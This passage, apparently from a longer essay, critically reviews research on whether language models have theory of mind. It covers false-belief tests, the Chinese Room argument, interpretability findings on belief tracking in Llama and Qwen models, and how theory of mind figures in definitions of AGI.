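Reasoning models now handle most of the kinds of changes to false-belief tests that GPT-3.5 failed on, so a perfect score now seems plausible. In the first version of his preprint, Kosinski asked what such a score would mean, and Ullman restates the answer as a dilemma. If language models pass the standard tests, either they have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it and psychologists may have to stop using them. Kosinski originally chose the first option.

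### Can a test work for children but not for machines?

Ullman rejects both options. A test can be valid for children and still be weak evidence about a machine, because people judge minds by what produced the answers as well as by the answers themselves, as the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who tells you to have a nice day, but not to ignore a recording triggered by a detector. Similarly, a child who passes the Sally-Anne test has encountered only a tiny fraction of the language that a model learns from, so the child is much less likely than the model to be recalling the answer.

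Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, make the same point with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. If the child touches their own forehead, they probably recognize themselves. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognizes itself or that the test is useless for children.

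This is a good answer to the dilemma, but the robot and the recording are easy cases because we know how they work. Nobody understood GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 nearly as well. Ullman's argument therefore justifies doubt that a model that passes has theory of mind, but not confidence that it lacks it. He also recommends strongly presuming that models lack it, since people readily see minds where there are none. That is sensible as long as evidence can overturn the presumption.

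### The Chinese Room

In the revised study, Kosinski discusses the view of Alan Turing and the philosopher Daniel Dennett that we can tell whether others think only by observing their behaviour. The best-known objection is John Searle's Chinese Room. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with instructions for answering Chinese messages. The replies convince people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the person is only following rules. Searle concludes that a computer can't truly understand language either.

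Some critics reply that the person and the instructions together understand Chinese. Kosinski agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands it, but thinks the room is a misleading picture of a neural network. The room is more like a single neuron, which processes signals and passes on the results without understanding them. A whole network can have abilities that none of its neurons has.

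To support this, Kosinski imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny Chinese Room. Each room's operator follows instructions for reproducing exactly what the original neuron did. None of the operators knows Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the replica brain would still understand the language and have theory of mind.

Kosinski then builds the replica by starting with one room and adding others. Once the network has a few million rooms, he trains it to predict the next word in Chinese texts, and it learns to write fluently and solve false-belief tests. With more rooms and some rearranging, it becomes the full replica. One room has no theory of mind and the replica does, so the ability must appear somewhere in between. Kosinski leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

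The argument depends on accepting that the replica understands Chinese, which a follower of Searle can deny. Even if we accept it, the argument shows only that *some* network of simple parts could have theory of mind. Unlike the replica, which copies the organization of a brain that already has this ability, a language model is trained to predict text, and it might do that in several different ways. It therefore isn't necessarily an intermediate stage between a neuron and a person.

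The argument is also not an answer to Ullman, who accepts that a machine could in principle have any human mental ability and doubts only that these models have theory of mind. Searle's argument, by contrast, would count against every possible program, so no test result could bear on it. It is also about genuine understanding, so Searle could still say that a system understood nothing even if it were excellent at working out what people believe and will do.

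Kosinski adds that the difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it is largely meaningless in practice. He quotes Turing's remark that people follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". But the process behind a model's answers also matters in practice, because it affects which new situations the model will get wrong.

### Behaviour matching and computation matching

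Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from two different ideas of what it means to have theory of mind. One is behaviour matching, in which a model gives the answers people give, and the other is computation matching, in which it reaches them by the kind of process people use.

A stricter version of computation matching requires that process to work like a theory. On this view, people have a general model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they run it backward to infer what someone believes from what they do. But psychologists disagree about whether people do this. People might instead imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. This disagreement makes it hard to say exactly what a language model's computations should match.

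Hu and colleagues use the distinction to explain why studies reached opposite conclusions. Most positive studies, including Kosinski's, checked whether models gave the same answers as people, while most negative ones, including Ullman's, used altered stories to test whether models reached their answers in a humanlike way. Both sets of findings can be correct if a model gives humanlike answers to standard stories through a process unlike the one people use.

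This explains a lot, but if people answer the transparent-bag question correctly, a model that gets it wrong also fails to match their behaviour. Part of the dispute is about which stories should count. People often fail altered stories too, so a model's failure on one doesn't prove that its process is unlike a person's.

### The same problem in two settings

A model might also have a theory of mind that differs from ours. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for features that any theory of mind should have. Such a theory should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply across different settings, and give predictions that fit its explanations.

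In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what was in each container, what Jason believed was in it and which fruit he liked, and asked which container he would open. They covered all 243 combinations. GPT-4o's answers matched a rule-based model of human reasoning more closely than they matched simplified versions of it that left out beliefs, desires or costs. This was an easy test, though, because the box was the right answer in 85% of cases.

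The second setting is a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and both last two hours. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Muchovej and colleagues consider the two problems logically equivalent, so a general theory of mind should produce matching answers. The full model of human reasoning still fitted GPT-4o best, but less closely than in the first setting.

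The table shows how well GPT-4o's answers in one setting correlated with its answers in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
| What the character believes and likes | 0.39 |

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o's explanations of people's actions were consistent with its predictions. If it infers from someone's choice of the later film that they like romance, it should also predict that someone who likes romance would choose that film, given the same beliefs. The stricter test used Bayes' rule, under which a belief is a more likely explanation of an action if it was likely to begin with and would probably lead to that action. In the more lenient test, the researchers gave GPT-4o the belief or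 desire it had inferred and checked only whether it predicted the original action. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both settings.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two settings aren't really equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance. Many people would also mind a long wait more than a short walk. A person with a good theory of mind might therefore answer differently in the two settings, and the study reports no results from people.

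The consistency check avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o's answers within a single setting. It is also a better response to Kosinski than another list of failures. Kosinski argues that failures can't prove that a model lacks theory of mind, just as seeing only white swans can't prove that there are no black ones. But contradictions between a model's predictions and its explanations are direct evidence against a single consistent theory behind both. Still, Muchovej and colleagues go too far when they call GPT-4o's predictions and explanations "unrelated", since the two can fall short of near-perfect agreement and still be related.

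They tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and used the probabilities of its immediate answers. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but reasoning models work through a problem before answering and have done much better on altered stories. The same checks on a reasoning model would be more informative about current systems.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can study a model's computations more directly if its developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how it processes text. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined two of Meta's Llama models and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. They gave each model stories in which two people working in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that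 person couldn't know.

Prakash and colleagues found that the models label each character, container and drink by its order in the story. A model stores the labels for a character and a container together with the drink that belongs to them. When a question mentions that character and container, the model uses their labels to identify the drink as the first or the second, then retrieves the word from that point in the story.

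The evidence comes from running a model on two stories and copying part of its internal state from one run into the other. In one example, the answer to the original story was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and the answer to the other story was tea, the first drink mentioned. A language model processes text in a series of layers. When the researchers copied the state from late layers into the run on the original story, the answer changed from coffee to tea, so they had copied the word itself. When they copied it from middle layers, the answer changed to beer, the first drink in the original story. Beer was not the right answer to either story, so the middle layers must have held something like "the first drink" rather than a particular word.

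If a story says that one character can observe the other, the models also retrieve information about the observed character and use it to update what the observer knows. When Prakash and colleagues copied the relevant state from a story with an observer into a story without one, the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

This is good evidence that the models had a systematic way of solving these stories and weren't just matching familiar words. But each experiment used eighty stories whose questions the model had already answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The characters also mostly lack information rather than hold false beliefs, which makes the stories simpler than the Sally-Anne test, although the researchers report finding the mechanism on another set of theory-of-mind questions too. And matching labels to items could help a model keep track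 of almost anything, such as which key opens which door, so the models may track who knows what in a simple story without any special concept of belief.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* covers far more models (41) but measures only the probabilities of their answers. It used 192 short passages in which a character either was or wasn't present when someone moved an object. Only 14 models reliably changed their answers depending on whether the character was present. The best model was right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size.

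The study also found that people and models were both more likely to choose the object's old location if the final sentence said what John "thinks" than if it said where he "looks", a cue that has little to do with tracking beliefs. The effect in people was about as large as in a typical model, so both might learn from ordinary language that "thinks" often introduces a mistake. But what John had seen affected people's choices much more than any model's. The study left out the strongest closed models, so it doesn't rule out learning to track beliefs from text alone.

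### From theory of mind to general intelligence

Tracking beliefs would not by itself show that a model has general intelligence. The model's scores would also have to reflect a real ability, and that ability would have to work in new situations and indicate something about intelligence as a whole.

The restaurant experiments support inferring an ability to track beliefs from high test scores, at least for simple stories and the models that Prakash and colleagues examined. They provide no direct evidence about GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not published. GPT-4's high scores on Kosinski's tasks suggest that it has some of this ability, though its failures with transparent containers suggest that the ability is fragile.

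Applying an ability in new situations is harder. Hu and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which GPT-4 could track beliefs in social situations but struggled to work out how to act on them. GPT-4.1 had a similar problem in Sohail and colleagues' employee game, but GPT-5 did not. Newer models may therefore be better at using what they infer, though the game is much simpler than everyday social life.

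How much success at belief tracking shows about general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Gary Marcus, a fierce critic of "Sparks", defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten areas worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Theory of mind is worth two points, within the area of reasoning about new problems. GPT-4 scored zero on theory of mind and 27 overall, while GPT-5 scored two and 57.

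By this definition, an AGI must have theory of mind, but having theory of mind is very little evidence that a system is an AGI. A system without it could still score 98, and theory of mind accounts for only two of the thirty points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4.

GPT-4's score of zero is hard to reconcile with its 75% on Kosinski's tasks. The questions may explain part of the gap. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the question is whether she is likely to know that the chips are moldy. Unlike Kosinski's stories, this one doesn't mention that she can't see inside, so a model has to infer it.

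The weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the definition treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system could get nine points for speed without being able to store new memories, and Reynolds doubts that it would be generally intelligent. The same worry applies to theory of mind, which is worth only two points, because a system that can't tell what people know may also be bad at teaching, negotiating and many other things.

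Google DeepMind's framework gives social abilities a more prominent place. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list social cognition among ten faculties and define it as interpreting social information and responding appropriately in social situations. They prefer a profile of strengths and weaknesses to a single total. In their framework, a system that lags behind people in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, however well it does in the others.

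Burnell and colleagues judge systems by what they can do rather than how they do it, which puts them on the side of behaviour matching. But they set a high standard of evidence, which includes private test questions in several formats, independent checks, and results from a representative sample of adults under the same conditions. The ten examples in "Sparks" fall far short of that standard. Burnell and colleagues also say that existing tests of social cognition leave large gaps.

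Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, an early reply to "Sparks", go further and deny that any list of successes can establish general intelligence. If a system isn't generally intelligent after completing some number of tasks, they argue, one more won't make it so. They think a generally intelligent system should be able to perform unlimited tasks and come up with new ones, guided by its own values and a model of the world. But their argument about one more task would also imply that heaps of sand don't exist, since one more grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. Successes on many unrelated tasks can add up to strong evidence even if no single one is decisive.

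The best defence of "Sparks" is that its case rested on many abilities, including mathematics, programming and writing as well as theory of mind. If a single model can do all these things without specific training for each, that is some evidence of generality. Success on false-belief stories adds to that evidence because reasoning about people seems very different from writing code. "Sparks" also claimed only an early form of general intelligence, so its argument didn't require GPT-4 to match people at everything.

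However, breadth helps only if the individual results hold up. Ma and colleagues object that "Sparks" greatly simplified a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad before GPT-4 solved it, and report that GPT-4's proof for the original was wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27 points, with more than half from general knowledge and from reading and writing, and none from reasoning about new problems. These scores could still count as an early and very uneven form of general intelligence, but they do not fit with "a very advanced theory of mind".
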